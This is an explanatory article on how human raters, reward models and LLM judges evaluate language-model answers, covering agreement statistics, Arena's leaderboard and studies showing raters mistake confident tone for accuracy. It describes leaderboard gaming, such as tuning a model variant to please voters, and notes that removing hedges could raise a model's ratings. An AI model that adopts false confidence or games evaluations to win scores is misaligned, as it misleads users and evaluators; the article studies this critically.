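# Human Preference Ratings, Reward Models and LLM Judges: How Evaluators Mistake Confident Tone for Accuracy

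## Who judges a model's answer, and what is being judged?

A large language model (LLM) is a computer program that writes text in reply to a prompt, and evaluation is the practice of grading that text. Developers use the grades to compare models and, in many cases, to train new ones. People, reward models and other language models do most of the grading. An answer's accuracy is separate from its tone, meaning how sure it sounds, but tone can sway an evaluator whose task is to grade accuracy.

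### Why a simple program cannot do the grading

Some questions need no evaluator of this kind. A multiple-choice test has a key, and a short program can check the model's choice against it. But Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues (2024) point out in *Judging the Judges* that this format tests a limited range of abilities and resembles the way people use these models less and less. People ask for explanations and advice, and the model replies in its own words.

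Even a question with one short answer is hard to grade automatically when the reply is free text. Suppose the question asks for the capital of Vanuatu, which is Port Vila. A program that requires an exact match will reject "The capital is Port Vila", while a looser program that accepts any reply containing "Port Vila" will also accept "It's Luganville, not Port Vila". Thakur and colleagues tried both kinds of program on nine models' answers to trivia questions. The exact-match program's agreement with human graders was 26 percentage points lower than the graders' agreement with one another. The looser program did better. It still misgraded many individual answers, but it ranked the nine models in almost the same order as people did, so a crude check can be good enough when only a ranking is needed.

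Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) argued in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* that it is extremely hard to write a rule-based program to grade answers to open-ended questions that have no reference answer. If the request is for a travel post about Hawaii, for example, there is no particular string for a program to check for, so a person or a model has to read the answer.

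### The three evaluators and the two formats

The first option is to have a person read one or more answers and record a verdict. This rater may be a paid worker, an expert in the subject or an ordinary chatbot user. Researchers commonly treat human verdicts as the standard for checking other methods, but collecting them is slow and expensive.

A reward model gives any answer a single score, which is higher for answers that people would probably like more. Developers train it on human comparisons of answers and use it mainly in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which they train a language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

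An LLM judge is a language model that is given a question and one or more answers, and prompted to compare or score them. The prompt usually includes a rubric, which is a set of written criteria for what to reward and what to penalise. Unlike a reward model, an LLM judge can give reasons for its verdict, though both the reasons and the verdict may be wrong.

Evaluators work in one of two formats. In a pairwise comparison, the evaluator sees two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one or declares a tie. In a pointwise rating, the evaluator sees one answer and gives it a score or a pass/fail verdict. Comparing every pair among ten models takes 45 comparisons per question, while rating them takes ten scores. But pointwise scores may miss a small difference between two good answers that a direct comparison would reveal. A pairwise verdict shows only which answer won, and that answer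 may still be false. Reward models learn from pairwise comparisons and then score answers one at a time.

In either format, the evaluator may also have a reference answer, a trusted correct answer to check against. The evaluator can then grade an answer about the capital of Vanuatu by checking whether it names the same city as the reference, without having to know the capital. Thakur and colleagues studied this easier job. Their judges graded answers to trivia questions that came with reference answers, and had to return one word, "correct" or "incorrect". Three human graders matched their own majority verdict on 98.5% of the answers, which suggests that there was little to dispute.

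### Preference and accuracy

Preference is about which answer an evaluator likes better, while accuracy is about whether the answer's claims are true. Preference is a sensible thing to measure for a poem or a travel post, where accuracy may hardly matter, but accuracy is almost all that matters when someone asks for the capital of Vanuatu.

People tend to like true answers when they can recognise them, so preference and accuracy often coincide. They can differ when the evaluator does not know the answer, or when the verdict also has to cover other qualities. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that their measure of helpfulness combines accuracy, relevance and creativity in a single score. Readers cannot tell from a high score which of the three earned it.

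The difference shows up when researchers test the same judges against both kinds of label. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 LLM judges on several benchmarks, including MT-Bench, where the labels record human experts' preferences, and JudgeBench, where they record which answer is objectively correct. Meta's Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth on MT-Bench and twentieth on JudgeBench. Part of that drop is an artefact, because the judges' MT-Bench scores are so close together that a small difference moves a judge several places. Even so, a judge's success at predicting human preferences is poor evidence that it can identify correct answers.

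### Words that carry confidence

Assertiveness, the firmness with which an answer states its claims, is a matter of degree. Linguists call a phrase that signals certainty, such as "I'm sure", a strengthener, and one that signals doubt, such as "I'm not certain, but", a weakener or hedge. A plain statement, such as "It's Port Vila", has neither. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) collected 76 different strengtheners and 105 weakeners from the output of nine language models. They put phrases that fell between the two in a separate class, and participants in their experiment varied widely in whether they would rely on an answer that opened with one.

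Readers tend to treat a plain statement as a confident one. Zhou and colleagues showed 25 people the openings of answers to hard trivia questions and asked whether they would rely on the answer or look it up. Participants chose to rely on plain statements nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on statements that expressed certainty. When a statement expressed uncertainty, they chose to look the answer up about 90% of the time. The study measured trust and did not ask participants to grade answers, but it means that removing every marker of confidence from an answer probably does not remove the impression of confidence.

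An authority cue is a citation, a credential or an institution's name that lends a claim credibility, as in "According to Wikipedia, it's Port Vila". Unlike "I'm sure", which adds no information about Vanuatu, "According to Wikipedia" adds a second claim, about what Wikipedia contains, and that claim can also be true or false. A genuine citation gives the evaluator something to check, but an invented one only looks like evidence.

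The following two answers to "What is the capital of Vanuatu?" are lightly adapted from the same study. "I'm not certain, but maybe Port Vila" is hedged and right. "I'm sure it's Luganville" is confident and wrong; Luganville is the country's second-largest city. A confident right answer and a hedged wrong one complete the four combinations of tone and accuracy.

| | Port Vila (right) | Luganville (wrong) |
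|---|---|---|
| **Weakener** | "I'm not certain, but maybe Port Vila" | "I'm not certain, but maybe Luganville" |
| **Strengthener** | "I'm sure it's Port Vila" | "I'm sure it's Luganville" |

Four answers make six possible pairs, which differ in what they can show. Suppose an evaluator is told to judge only whether the city is right.

- Two pairs keep the city and change the wording. These are matched pairs, and the evaluator should call each a tie. A consistent preference for one wording over the other is tone bias: a change in the verdict caused by wording alone.
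- Two pairs keep the wording and change the city. The evaluator should pick Port Vila both times, and a failure here points to missing knowledge, since tone cannot explain it.
- One pair sets the confident right answer against the hedged wrong one. Here an evaluator who knows the capital and an evaluator who merely likes confidence will pick the same answer, so the verdict reveals very little.
- The last pair sets the hedged right answer against the confident wrong one. Accuracy and assertiveness now pull in opposite directions. It is the most telling pair for an evaluator who knows the capital, because only the wording could draw such an evaluator to Luganville.

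The same method works with any set of questions. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) describes a dataset with three versions of each model-written answer: one with a strengthener, one with a weakener and one with no marker.

Preferring "I'm sure it's Port Vila" to the hedged version is reasonable if the rater is judging usefulness, because a reader who wants to book a flight is better off with the firm answer. By the same reasoning, "I'm sure it's Luganville" is worse than its hedged version, because it is more likely to mislead. This reasoning does not apply if the rater is judging which answer is true, and many evaluations never make clear whether to judge usefulness or truth.

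Tone can also be evidence of accuracy. If a model's confident statements are right more often than its hedged ones, an evaluator who does not know the capital has some reason to lean towards the confident answer. Calibration is the match between how confident statements sound and how often they are right. When Zhou and colleagues tested models from 2023 on four-option exam questions, answers with a strengthener were right 53% of the time and answers with a weakener 32%. Tone was therefore some guide to accuracy in those tests, but a weak one, since nearly half of the confident answers were wrong.

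### Agreement between evaluators

When nobody has the correct answers, a natural way to check an evaluator is to see whether a second one reaches the same verdicts. Raw agreement, the share of cases on which the two match, is easy to compute. It tends to make evaluators look more reliable than they are, because some matches happen by chance, as they would if two people tossed coins.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It takes the agreement beyond chance and divides it by the most agreement beyond chance that was possible:

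kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no better than chance. Suppose two evaluators compare 100 pairs of answers, with no ties. They agree on 80 pairs, and each picks answer A 70% of the time. If they chose independently, both would pick A in 0.70 × 0.70 = 49% of pairs and both would pick B in 0.30 × 0.30 = 9%. Chance agreement is 58%, so kappa is (0.80 − 0.58) / 0.42 = 0.52. Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix (2025), in *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics*, suggest that kappa is often easier to understand in terms of disagreement. Here the evaluators disagree on 20% of pairs, which is 52% lower than the 42% expected by chance.

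The correction is often large. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review of medical uses, cites a study with 80% raw agreement and a kappa of 0.59 on the same data. On JudgeBench, Norman and colleagues found that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, matched the correctness label on 66.7% of items, but its kappa was only 0.31.

Kappa depends heavily on how lopsided the verdicts are. If the two evaluators above still agreed on 80% of pairs but each picked A 90% of the time, chance agreement would be 82% and kappa would drop to about −0.11. The evaluators could be picking A out of habit, or A could really be better in nearly every pair, in which case kappa would be misleadingly low. Randomising which answer appears as A makes the second explanation less likely. Chance agreement can also be defined in different ways. Thakur and colleagues switched from Cohen's kappa to a close relative, Scott's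 pi, which assumes that both evaluators pick A at the same overall rate. In the worked example they do, so the two measures are equal.

A more serious limitation is that no correction for chance can detect a shared mistake. Suppose two evaluators judge 100 pairs like the hedged "Port Vila" and the confident "Luganville", with the order of the answers randomised. If both always pick the more confident answer, they will agree on every pair. Each picks A about half the time, so chance agreement is about 50% and kappa is 1, even though both evaluators are wrong every time.

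Real evaluators are nowhere near that bad, but their errors overlap. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested three leading LLM judges from three different companies on pairs of answers where the better one was known. Each judge was right on 91–93% of the pairs, yet they made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. Picking judges from different companies did not help. The average correlation between these three judges' errors was 0.56, against 0.42 for three judges from Google alone, where 0 means unrelated errors and 1 means errors on exactly the same pairs.

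Hossain and colleagues also estimated how much statistical information a panel of judges provides. If *n* judges have an average error correlation of *r*, the panel provides about as much as *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent judges. Their main panel of ten smaller judges had a correlation of 0.21, making it equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. This figure describes how precisely the panel estimates an average and does not predict how often a majority vote will be right. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) used a similar calculation on three tasks about what one can infer from a short text, and found that its 32 judges amounted to about two independent votes.

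Some of the overlap arises because judges make the same mistakes as the models they grade. An LLM judge that would give Luganville as the capital will pass an answer that names Luganville. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that judges overstated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves because they marked a wrong answer as correct whenever they made the same mistake. Shared mistakes may not explain all of the overlap. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares LLM judges with a second type of automated judge and finds that the two types agree with each other more than with the reference labels. The paper lists several possible causes, from overly literal reading to disagreement among the human raters, and concludes that its data cannot separate them. A shared preference for confident wording would produce the same pattern, but none of these studies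 was designed to isolate it.

Finding errors that evaluators share requires comparing their verdicts with labels from another source. Hossain and colleagues recommend setting aside a small set of trusted examples to measure how accurate each judge is and which mistakes the judges have in common.

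## How do people's pairwise votes become a score, and what do they measure?

Arena is a public website where people compare language models' answers, and its leaderboard is the best-known ranking built on human votes. It opened in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, later became LMArena, and announced its current name in January 2026. The basic scoring method is the same for any set of pairwise comparisons.

### From one vote to a ranking

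*Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes how the site of the same name collects votes. A visitor types any prompt, and two models answer it side by side under the labels "Model A" and "Model B". The visitor can continue the conversation before voting for A, B, a tie or "both are bad". The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. Hiding the names keeps a model's reputation from influencing the vote, and placing the answers in random order evens out any habit of favouring the one on the left.

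A simple count of wins would be unfair to a model that happened to meet strong opponents. The operators therefore use the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method from 1952 that assigns each competitor a single strength. If models A and B have strengths *a* and *b*, the probability that A wins a vote is

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a − b)))

If A and B are equally strong, A's probability of winning is 50%, and it rises towards 100% as A becomes stronger relative to B. We can also solve the formula for the gap in strength that corresponds to a given win rate. Suppose A wins 64% of its votes against B. The odds are 0.64 / 0.36 = 1.78, and their natural logarithm, called the log-odds, is 0.575, so *a* − *b* = 0.575.

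Leaderboards usually convert the log-odds to the Elo scale from chess, where a gap of 400 points means odds of ten to one. The conversion multiplies the log-odds by 400 / ln(10), or about 173.7. A 64% win rate is therefore a gap of about 100 Elo points. The last column below shows roughly how many direct votes it takes for the expected lead to equal the 95% margin of error.

| Elo gap | Expected win rate | Votes needed, roughly |
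|---|---|---|
| 10 | 51.4% | 4,600 |
| 50 | 57.1% | 190 |
| 100 | 64.0% | 50 |
| 200 | 76.0% | 15 |

If A is 100 points above B and B is 100 points above C, then A is 200 points above C and should beat it 76% of the time, even if nobody has ever compared the two. To rank many models, a program finds the scores that make the recorded votes most probable and computes an interval of uncertainty around each one. Chiang and colleagues rank one model above another only if its whole interval lies above the other's, so several models can share a rank.

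The method depends on assumptions that may not hold for real votes. It assumes that preferences are consistent, so a model that beats B should also beat any model B beats. It also assumes that a chain of opponents links every pair of models, and that the votes are a fair sample of each model's performance.

The formula uses only the differences between strengths, so adding 100 points to every score would not change any prediction. A score of 1400 therefore means nothing without the scores of other models. If every model on the site became less accurate to the same degree, the ranking might not change.

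### Why people compare answers instead of scoring them

Chiang and colleagues chose pairwise comparison because it is difficult to hold thousands of strangers to one grading standard. One person might give seven out of ten to an answer that another would give five. People can choose between two answers without agreeing on what each score means.

Voters' standards also change over time. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, studied 1.26 million Arena votes from May 2023 to August 2024, all on pairs of models whose versions stayed fixed. A "both are bad" vote is an absolute judgment, because the voter has to decide whether either answer is good enough. The share of these votes averaged 17.1%, and for the same pair of models it rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. Fourteen pairs had enough votes in both years to compare directly, and the share rose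 in all fourteen, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall.

The rise most likely happened because voters became harder to please as better models appeared. Chen and colleagues also found it when they compared the same voters' earlier and later votes, and it remained after they controlled for the language, subject and difficulty of the prompt. The public log contains no prompt text, so they could not rule out every change in what people asked.

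Voters' choices between two answers were much steadier. When voters picked a winner in 2024, they chose the stronger model about as often in August as in January. The stronger model's share had fallen during 2023, but votes were scarce then and covered only a small set of early models. A general rise in voters' standards affects both answers in a comparison, so it mostly cancels out.

An expectation about one particular model does not cancel out. Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026), in *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, recruited 162 people in the United States through an online research platform and assigned each person one of six models, three from OpenAI's GPT family and three from Anthropic's Claude family. Participants first read a page that supposedly described their model. A third of them read an accurate description, a third read about a stronger model from the same family,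 and the rest read about a weaker one. They then used their assigned model to recreate a picture, write a job-application message and invent funny acronyms.

The descriptions affected people's ratings before anyone had typed a prompt. People who expected a stronger model than they would get rated its intelligence at 5.46 out of 7 on average, against 4.79 among people who expected a weaker one. On a five-point scale of usefulness and ease of use, the averages were 4.21 and 3.96. After the three tasks, the first group's ratings had fallen and the second group's had risen, and the paper reports that a smaller gap remained. Its significance tests of the gap cover only the ratings before use, so the evidence for the remaining gap is weaker than for the initial one.

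Morabito and colleagues also looked at what predicted the change in each person's ratings of usefulness and intelligence. Whether the model had met expectations had standardised coefficients of 0.47 for usefulness and 0.50 for intelligence, accounting for about 22% and 25% of the variation. Growth in people's confidence in working with the model predicted the changes about as well. The quality of what people produced had coefficients of −0.01 and 0.11, neither distinguishable from zero.

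This striking contrast is probably overstated. The quality scores came from an LLM judge, GPT-5, and had a correlation of only 0.30 with human raters' scores. The human raters agreed with one another no better, but with a measure this noisy, a real link between quality and ratings could easily go undetected. Asking people whether a model met their expectations is also close to asking whether their opinion of it has improved.

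The paper extends its conclusion to the votes behind public leaderboards, but its experiment does not support this because participants rated one named model on a scale, whereas Arena's voters compare two unnamed ones. The study better supports the paper's recommendation to hide model names, though that may not be enough if voters can recognise a model by its style.

### What a comparison discards

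A vote does not record how much better the winner was. A vote from someone who slightly prefers A's phrasing counts as much as one from someone who spots a dangerous error in B. Collecting more votes does not fix this, because a win rate measures how often people prefer a model, not how strongly. Two models with the same 64% win rate could therefore be very different to use. One could be a little better than its rival on every prompt, while the other could win every vote on 28% of prompts and split the rest evenly.

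The score also doesn't reflect why each person voted, so a win for a correct answer adds no more to it than a win for a friendlier one.

A win also does not mean that the answer was true. Voters can use Arena's "both are bad" button to reject two false answers, but only if they notice the mistakes. Even then, the vote does not record whether the answers were false or just unhelpful.

### What voters judge well and what they miss

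Human votes work best when the person who asked the question is the right person to judge the answer. For example, someone who asks for a birthday poem can judge it without a reference answer.

Arena's prompts also come from real users. By January 2024, about 90,000 people had cast 240,000 votes in more than 100 languages. Chiang and colleagues used software to sort the prompts by topic and found 600 clusters, the largest with only 1% of the prompts. Because people keep asking new questions, a developer cannot simply train a model on the test. But the gap between two models' scores depends on the mix of questions. Using an LLM judge instead of voters, Chiang and colleagues found that GPT-4 beat Meta's Llama 2 70B on 97% of a sample of game-programming prompts but only 53% of prompts about films.

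Factual accuracy is harder for voters to judge. Chiang and colleagues asked graduate students to judge a random sample of Arena's battles without seeing the models' names, and to check the facts with a search engine. Each comparison took three to five minutes. The students agreed with the original voters on 73–83% of battles and with each other on 79–90%. Chiang and colleagues attributed most of the difference to voters making mistakes or overlooking factual errors.

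They take these figures as a sign of decent vote quality, but agreement was likely because every battle set GPT-4-Turbo against a clearly weaker model. Against Llama 2 13B, GPT-4-Turbo won 81% of the time with Arena's voters and 89% with one of the students. Two people who independently chose it at those rates, with no ties, would agree on about 75% of battles by chance. The win rates are more informative, and they show that both students favoured GPT-4-Turbo more than the voters did, against both opponents. Careful checking therefore seems to have widened the gap between a strong model and a weak one.

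Surge AI, a company that sells human-labelled data and therefore competes with free voting, judged the votes much more harshly. It reviewed 500 votes from the leaderboard and disagreed with 52% of them. The examples it gives show that voters do reward false answers. The 52% is harder to interpret, because close contests produce more disagreement than the lopsided ones the students judged.

*Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024), a survey of the field, gives cost as one reason for using LLM judges in place of people. At the students' pace, the 4,600 comparisons needed to separate two models 10 Elo points apart would take between 230 and 380 hours. Arena avoids paying voters by offering them free access to models, but it has to wait for people to visit. In early 2024 it received one or two thousand votes a day, spread across more than 50 models.

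A public voting site also can't control who votes. Chiang and colleagues expected their voters to be mainly hobbyists and researchers, who may not want what a nurse or an accountant wants from a model. Voters also don't have equal influence, because some vote far more often than others. In the data that Chen and colleagues studied, the most active 1% of voter identifiers cast 22% of the votes.

### The Llama 4 episode

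In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick for anyone to download. Its launch announcement, which the programmer Simon Willison reproduced on his blog, gave an LMArena Elo score of 1417 for "an experimental chat version", which was different from the version Meta released.

LMArena responded by publishing more than 2,000 of the experimental model's battles. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) describes the model's answers as consistently longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons. LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the model for human preference. Meta replied that it experiments with many variants, and heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out that the rules did not expressly forbid customised models. LMArena then changed its policies and added the downloadable version. According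 to AiNews, that version ranked below several older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

The two versions may have differed in more than style, so the episode cannot show how many votes the formatting won. But it shows how far apart two versions of one model can score when a developer tunes one to please voters. Statistically adjusting scores for length and formatting can remove part of such an advantage.

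### The Leaderboard Illusion and the operators' reply

Later that month, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) argued in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that the leaderboard had wider problems. They combined several sets of records covering about two million battles and 243 models. The paper discloses that several of the researchers worked for Cohere, whose own models compete on the leaderboard.

Singh and colleagues objected mainly to private testing. LMArena let developers enter unreleased models under anonymous labels and then publish a score only for the version they released. The researchers counted 27 such variants from Meta in the run-up to Llama 4 and ten from Google, but found none from academic laboratories.

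Choosing the best of many variants raises a score partly through luck, because every score has some random error and the highest is likely to have an error in its favor. Singh and colleagues demonstrated this by entering the same model twice under different labels. One copy scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models between them. Arena's operators objected on its website that the two intervals overlapped and the difference was ordinary noise. That is correct, but a developer exploits this noise by keeping only the best score. The published intervals imply a standard error of roughly 11 points. With errors of that size, the best score among 27 identical copies would be about 20 points too high on average.

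The advantage may not last, and its size is disputed. A simulation in *The Leaderboard Illusion* suggested large gains, though the paper is inconsistent about how large. Its summary gives about 100 points for ten variants, while its main text gives about 50 points for 20. The operators replied that the result depended on an arbitrary assumption about how much the variants differ. They estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking towards zero as new votes arrive. The operators have the better argument about gains that come from luck, provided that the released model keeps collecting votes.

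Real differences between variants do not shrink in this way. A developer that tests 27 variants can find the one that voters like best. The operators consider this a benefit because a good benchmark should help people find the best model, and it is a benefit if the aim is to please voters. But if voters also reward length or a confident tone, testing many variants will select for those qualities too, and collecting more votes will not correct this.

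Singh and colleagues also objected that Arena data was shared unequally. They estimated that Google's and OpenAI's models had each received about a fifth of it, while 83 open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, together received 30%. When they raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from Arena prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but it improved little on other tasks. Arena's operators replied that ArenaHard uses 500 fixed questions and an LLM judge, so the gain may not carry over to human votes. The result still suggests that a model can improve at Arena-style questions without improving much elsewhere.

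A third complaint was that LMArena had quietly stopped showing 205 of the 243 models while listing only 47 as retired. Once a model is retired, voters no longer judge it against new models or on new kinds of prompt, so its old score is harder to compare with recent ones.

The operators accepted some of the criticism. Willison had complained that their first response ignored the incentive to test dozens of models and hide the weaker results. The September version of LMArena's *Leaderboard Policy* (2025) states that every developer may test multiple variants, subject to capacity. It marks a score as preliminary until the released model has collected enough new votes, and it commits LMArena to publishing a list of retired models. But developers still receive the results for unreleased models privately. The policy also doesn't adopt either request from Singh and colleagues, who had asked LMArena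 to publish every score and to limit private variants, suggesting three at a time.

The dispute has not reduced the leaderboard's reach. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* for October 2026 lists new entries in the rankings for web development and for agents (models that carry out tasks with software tools). TechCrunch's *The leaderboard "you can't game," funded by the companies it ranks* reports a valuation of $1.7 billion. Funding from ranked companies gives outsiders an extra reason to check the rankings, which they can partly do because Arena still releases a fraction of its data.

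## Do human raters take a confident tone for accuracy?

An Arena vote records which answer someone preferred, but not whether a false answer won because it sounded confident. To test that, researchers have to vary the tone of answers and compare people's judgments with a more careful check of the facts. The evidence suggests that people often mistake confidence for accuracy, mainly when they cannot check a claim or don't take the time to. In ordinary preference data, however, raters seem to dislike doubt more than they like certainty.

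### An experiment with hidden instructions

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, asked five language models to summarise news articles, write product descriptions and answer how-to questions. For some answers, they told the model to respond in a "cautious, defensive and uncertain way", as if it did not know the topic. For others, they told it to respond authoritatively and persuasively, as if it knew the topic very well. They asked for simple language in a third set and complex language in a fourth, and added no instruction for the rest. Raters saw the answers but not the instructions.

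The researchers recruited raters through the online platform Prolific and divided them into groups. One group marked each answer for seven kinds of error, including factual errors and inconsistencies (misstatements of information given in the request). A second group scored overall quality from 1 to 5. A third rated how assertive and complex each answer was, and its ratings confirmed that the instructions had worked.

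A change of tone might also change how many errors an answer contains. Hosking and his colleagues therefore checked 300 of the 1,500 answers themselves. They left refusals out of the comparison because the cautious instruction had raised the refusal rate from 3.5% to 24%. The table gives the share of answers in which each group reported an error.

| Hidden instruction | Factual errors, crowd | Factual errors, researchers | Inconsistencies, crowd | Inconsistencies, researchers |
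|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 8.5% | 14.6% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% | 5.0% | 15.2% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 2.6% | 19.3% |

Crowd raters reported factual errors most often in the cautious answers and least often in the assertive ones, while the researchers found the reverse. The crowd raters reported errors at more than half the researchers' rate in cautious answers, but at less than a tenth of it in assertive ones.

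Lack of knowledge cannot fully explain this. A rater can spot an inconsistency in a news summary just by comparing the summary with the article in the request, yet the crowd missed these errors in much the same pattern.

Lack of time is a likelier cause. Raters were instructed to look facts up online, but they earned £0.60 for each pair of answers, and median earnings across the experiments were over £13 an hour. If that median holds for this task, a typical rater spent less than three minutes reading a request and checking two answers for seven kinds of error. The graduate students who rechecked Arena's votes spent three to five minutes on each pair, and they only had to pick a winner.

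### How firm the numbers are

The researchers' own sample was small. Their percentages correspond to 6 factual errors in 48 cautious answers, 12 in 59 answers with no added instruction and 14 in 57 assertive answers. Differences of that size could easily be due to chance, so the experiment does not establish that assertive answers are more likely to contain errors.

The gap between the two groups' rates is more important. It was 5.4 percentage points for cautious answers and 22.3 for assertive ones. These gaps differ by about 17 points, with a margin of error of about 15 according to a rough calculation that treats the samples as independent. The effect is probably real, but its size is very uncertain. The comparison between assertive answers and answers with no added instruction is inconclusive.

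The totals also don't show whether the two groups flagged the same answers. A cautious tone may have made the crowd more accurate by helping them catch more of the real errors, or less accurate by leading them to flag true statements that sounded doubtful.

The answers were also not matched pairs, because the instructions changed their content as well as their tone. When asked how to make sloe gin, one model given the cautious instruction claimed little knowledge of it and explained how to make ordinary gin instead. Hosking and colleagues noticed that cautious answers tended to be shorter and to contain fewer claims that could be wrong. Their own check allows for different error rates, but not for the possibility that errors are easier to find in short answers. They also acknowledge that they were not strictly unbiased experts. The models all date from 2023 or earlier, so we can infer little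 about current systems from their error rates.

A confident tone may also work indirectly, by making an answer seem better in every respect. In an earlier part of the study, the researchers included some answers to a different request. Raters correctly marked these as irrelevant, but they also reported more factual errors in them, even though being irrelevant does not make a statement false. Their bad overall impression apparently affected how they judged accuracy.

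The crowd also under-reported repetition in assertive answers. The researchers found it in 10.5% of them, though that amounts to only six answers, and the crowd reported it in 1.2%. Noticing a repeated sentence doesn't depend on trusting the writer, so a belief that confident writers know their facts would not explain this gap. Style does not always matter, since complex language had little effect on how often the crowd reported factual errors (5.1% for simple answers and 4.4% for complex ones).

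### Assertiveness and overall quality

Ratings of assertiveness and overall quality had a correlation of 0.68 in the same study, so either one accounts for about 46% of the variation in the other. This does not show that assertiveness caused the higher scores, since good answers may sound more assertive. The study also asked raters how "assertive and persuasive" each answer was, which makes the problem worse because good answers are usually more persuasive than bad ones.

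The hidden instructions give better evidence of whether tone affects ratings. The assertive instruction raised quality scores only slightly, while the cautious instruction produced the lowest scores. Some of that drop may be because the cautious answers included many refusals.

Factual errors had little influence on overall scores. In the first part of the study, one group of raters marked errors in 900 texts, and another group scored the quality of the texts by whatever criteria they thought important. A regression then estimated how much each kind of error lowered the score. Refusing a reasonable request had the largest effect, while factual errors and inconsistencies had much smaller ones.

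The low weight on accuracy reflects both errors that raters forgave and errors that they missed, so it doesn't show that people don't care about accuracy. The regression used the crowd's error reports, and in the later experiment the crowd missed most of the factual errors that the researchers found.

Hosking and colleagues also compared the five models. At the same quality score, Meta's Llama 2 13B sounded more assertive than the others, and Cohere's Command 52B sounded less assertive. The researchers offer this as preliminary evidence that RLHF increases assertiveness more than quality, because Llama 2 was trained with RLHF and Command learned from preference scores in a different way. The models differ in many other respects, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of RLHF. Two of the three researchers also worked for Cohere. The comparison does show that a model can earn good scores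 while sounding less sure than Llama 2.

### Rewarding certainty and punishing doubt

If raters prefer "I'm sure it's Port Vila" to "I'm not certain, but maybe Port Vila", they might be rewarding the first answer for its certainty, punishing the second for its doubt, or both. A test can separate these effects only if it also includes the plain statement "It's Port Vila". Raters who reward certainty will prefer "I'm sure it's Port Vila" to the plain statement, and raters who punish doubt will prefer the plain statement to the hedged one.

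Zhou and colleagues looked for both effects in four preference datasets that developers had used to train a reward model. Three contain human comparisons of web-based answers, summaries and chatbot conversations, respectively. Judging by its name, the fourth is synthetic, so it may not record human choices directly.

The researchers counted expressions of confidence and uncertainty in the answers that raters chose and rejected. Weakeners, or hedges, appeared in 4.47% of chosen answers and 5.02% of rejected ones, so hedged answers did slightly worse. But strengtheners, phrases like "I'm sure", were also slightly rarer in chosen answers, at 2.72% against 2.95%, so raters were evidently not rewarding them.

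Comparisons between answers with different markers gave a similar result. Raters chose hedged answers 8% less often than strengthened ones and 9% less often than plain ones. They chose plain answers 9% more often than strengthened ones. Zhou and colleagues conclude that people are biased against uncertainty rather than in favour of certainty. The figures fit that conclusion, but raters also seem to mildly dislike strengtheners, which the paper emphasises less.

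These effects are small, and the answers differed in content as well as wording, so raters may have rejected some hedged answers because they were worse. Quality scores in the hidden-instruction experiment fit the same pattern, rising slightly for assertive answers and falling more for cautious ones. The crowd's reports of factual errors fit it less clearly. Compared with answers that had no added instruction, reports fell by 2.1 percentage points for assertive answers and rose by 2.8 points for cautious ones, and neither change is clearly distinguishable from chance.

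The distinction affects how a developer can use tone to raise a model's scores. If raters reward certainty, adding "I'm sure" to every answer will raise them. If raters only punish doubt, adding the phrase will have no effect, but deleting every hedge will help. Either change may affect readers in much the same way, because people treat a plain statement as a confident one, even when it is a wrong answer with its hedge removed.

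### When trusting confidence is reasonable

People have good reason to pay attention to tone, since a colleague who says "I'm sure" is usually more likely to be right than one who says "maybe". Models' tone also carried some information in Zhou and colleagues' exam-question tests, where confidently worded answers were right 53% of the time and hedged ones 32%.

Participants in the reliance experiment saw only the opening phrase of each answer. They relied on answers that began "I'm sure it's" 88% of the time, "I'm pretty sure it's" 52%, "I think it's" 44% and "Maybe it's" 16%. Overall, reliance was about 80 percentage points higher for strengtheners than for weakeners, while accuracy differed by only 21 points.

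That comparison overstates the mistake, because a choice between two actions can turn a modest difference in probability into opposite decisions. Suppose that relying on a right answer gains one point, relying on a wrong one costs *c* points, and looking it up scores zero. If the answer has a probability *p* of being right, relying on it pays when

*p* > *c* / (1 + *c*)

If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, an answer is worth relying on only when it is more than 50% likely to be right. A reader would then make the best use of a weak signal by always relying on answers with a 53% chance of being right, which is just enough, and never on those with a 32% chance. If a wrong answer does twice as much harm, the threshold rises to 67% and the reader should look up both kinds. With models this unreliable, relying on nearly every confident answer would therefore be defensible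 in a trivia game but reckless for a drug dose.

Zhou and colleagues ran such a game, with equal stakes and feedback after each of 50 questions. Three groups of 25 people each played a different version. In the first, every confident answer was right and every hedged one was wrong. Players learned the pattern in about 20 rounds and made the right choice 97% of the time overall.

In the first 20 rounds of the second version, five of the confident answers were wrong and only 66% were right. Players relied on 81% of the confident answers, which the paper calls overreliance. But a player who didn't know the capitals would have earned the most points, on average, by relying on all of them, since 66% is above the 50% threshold.

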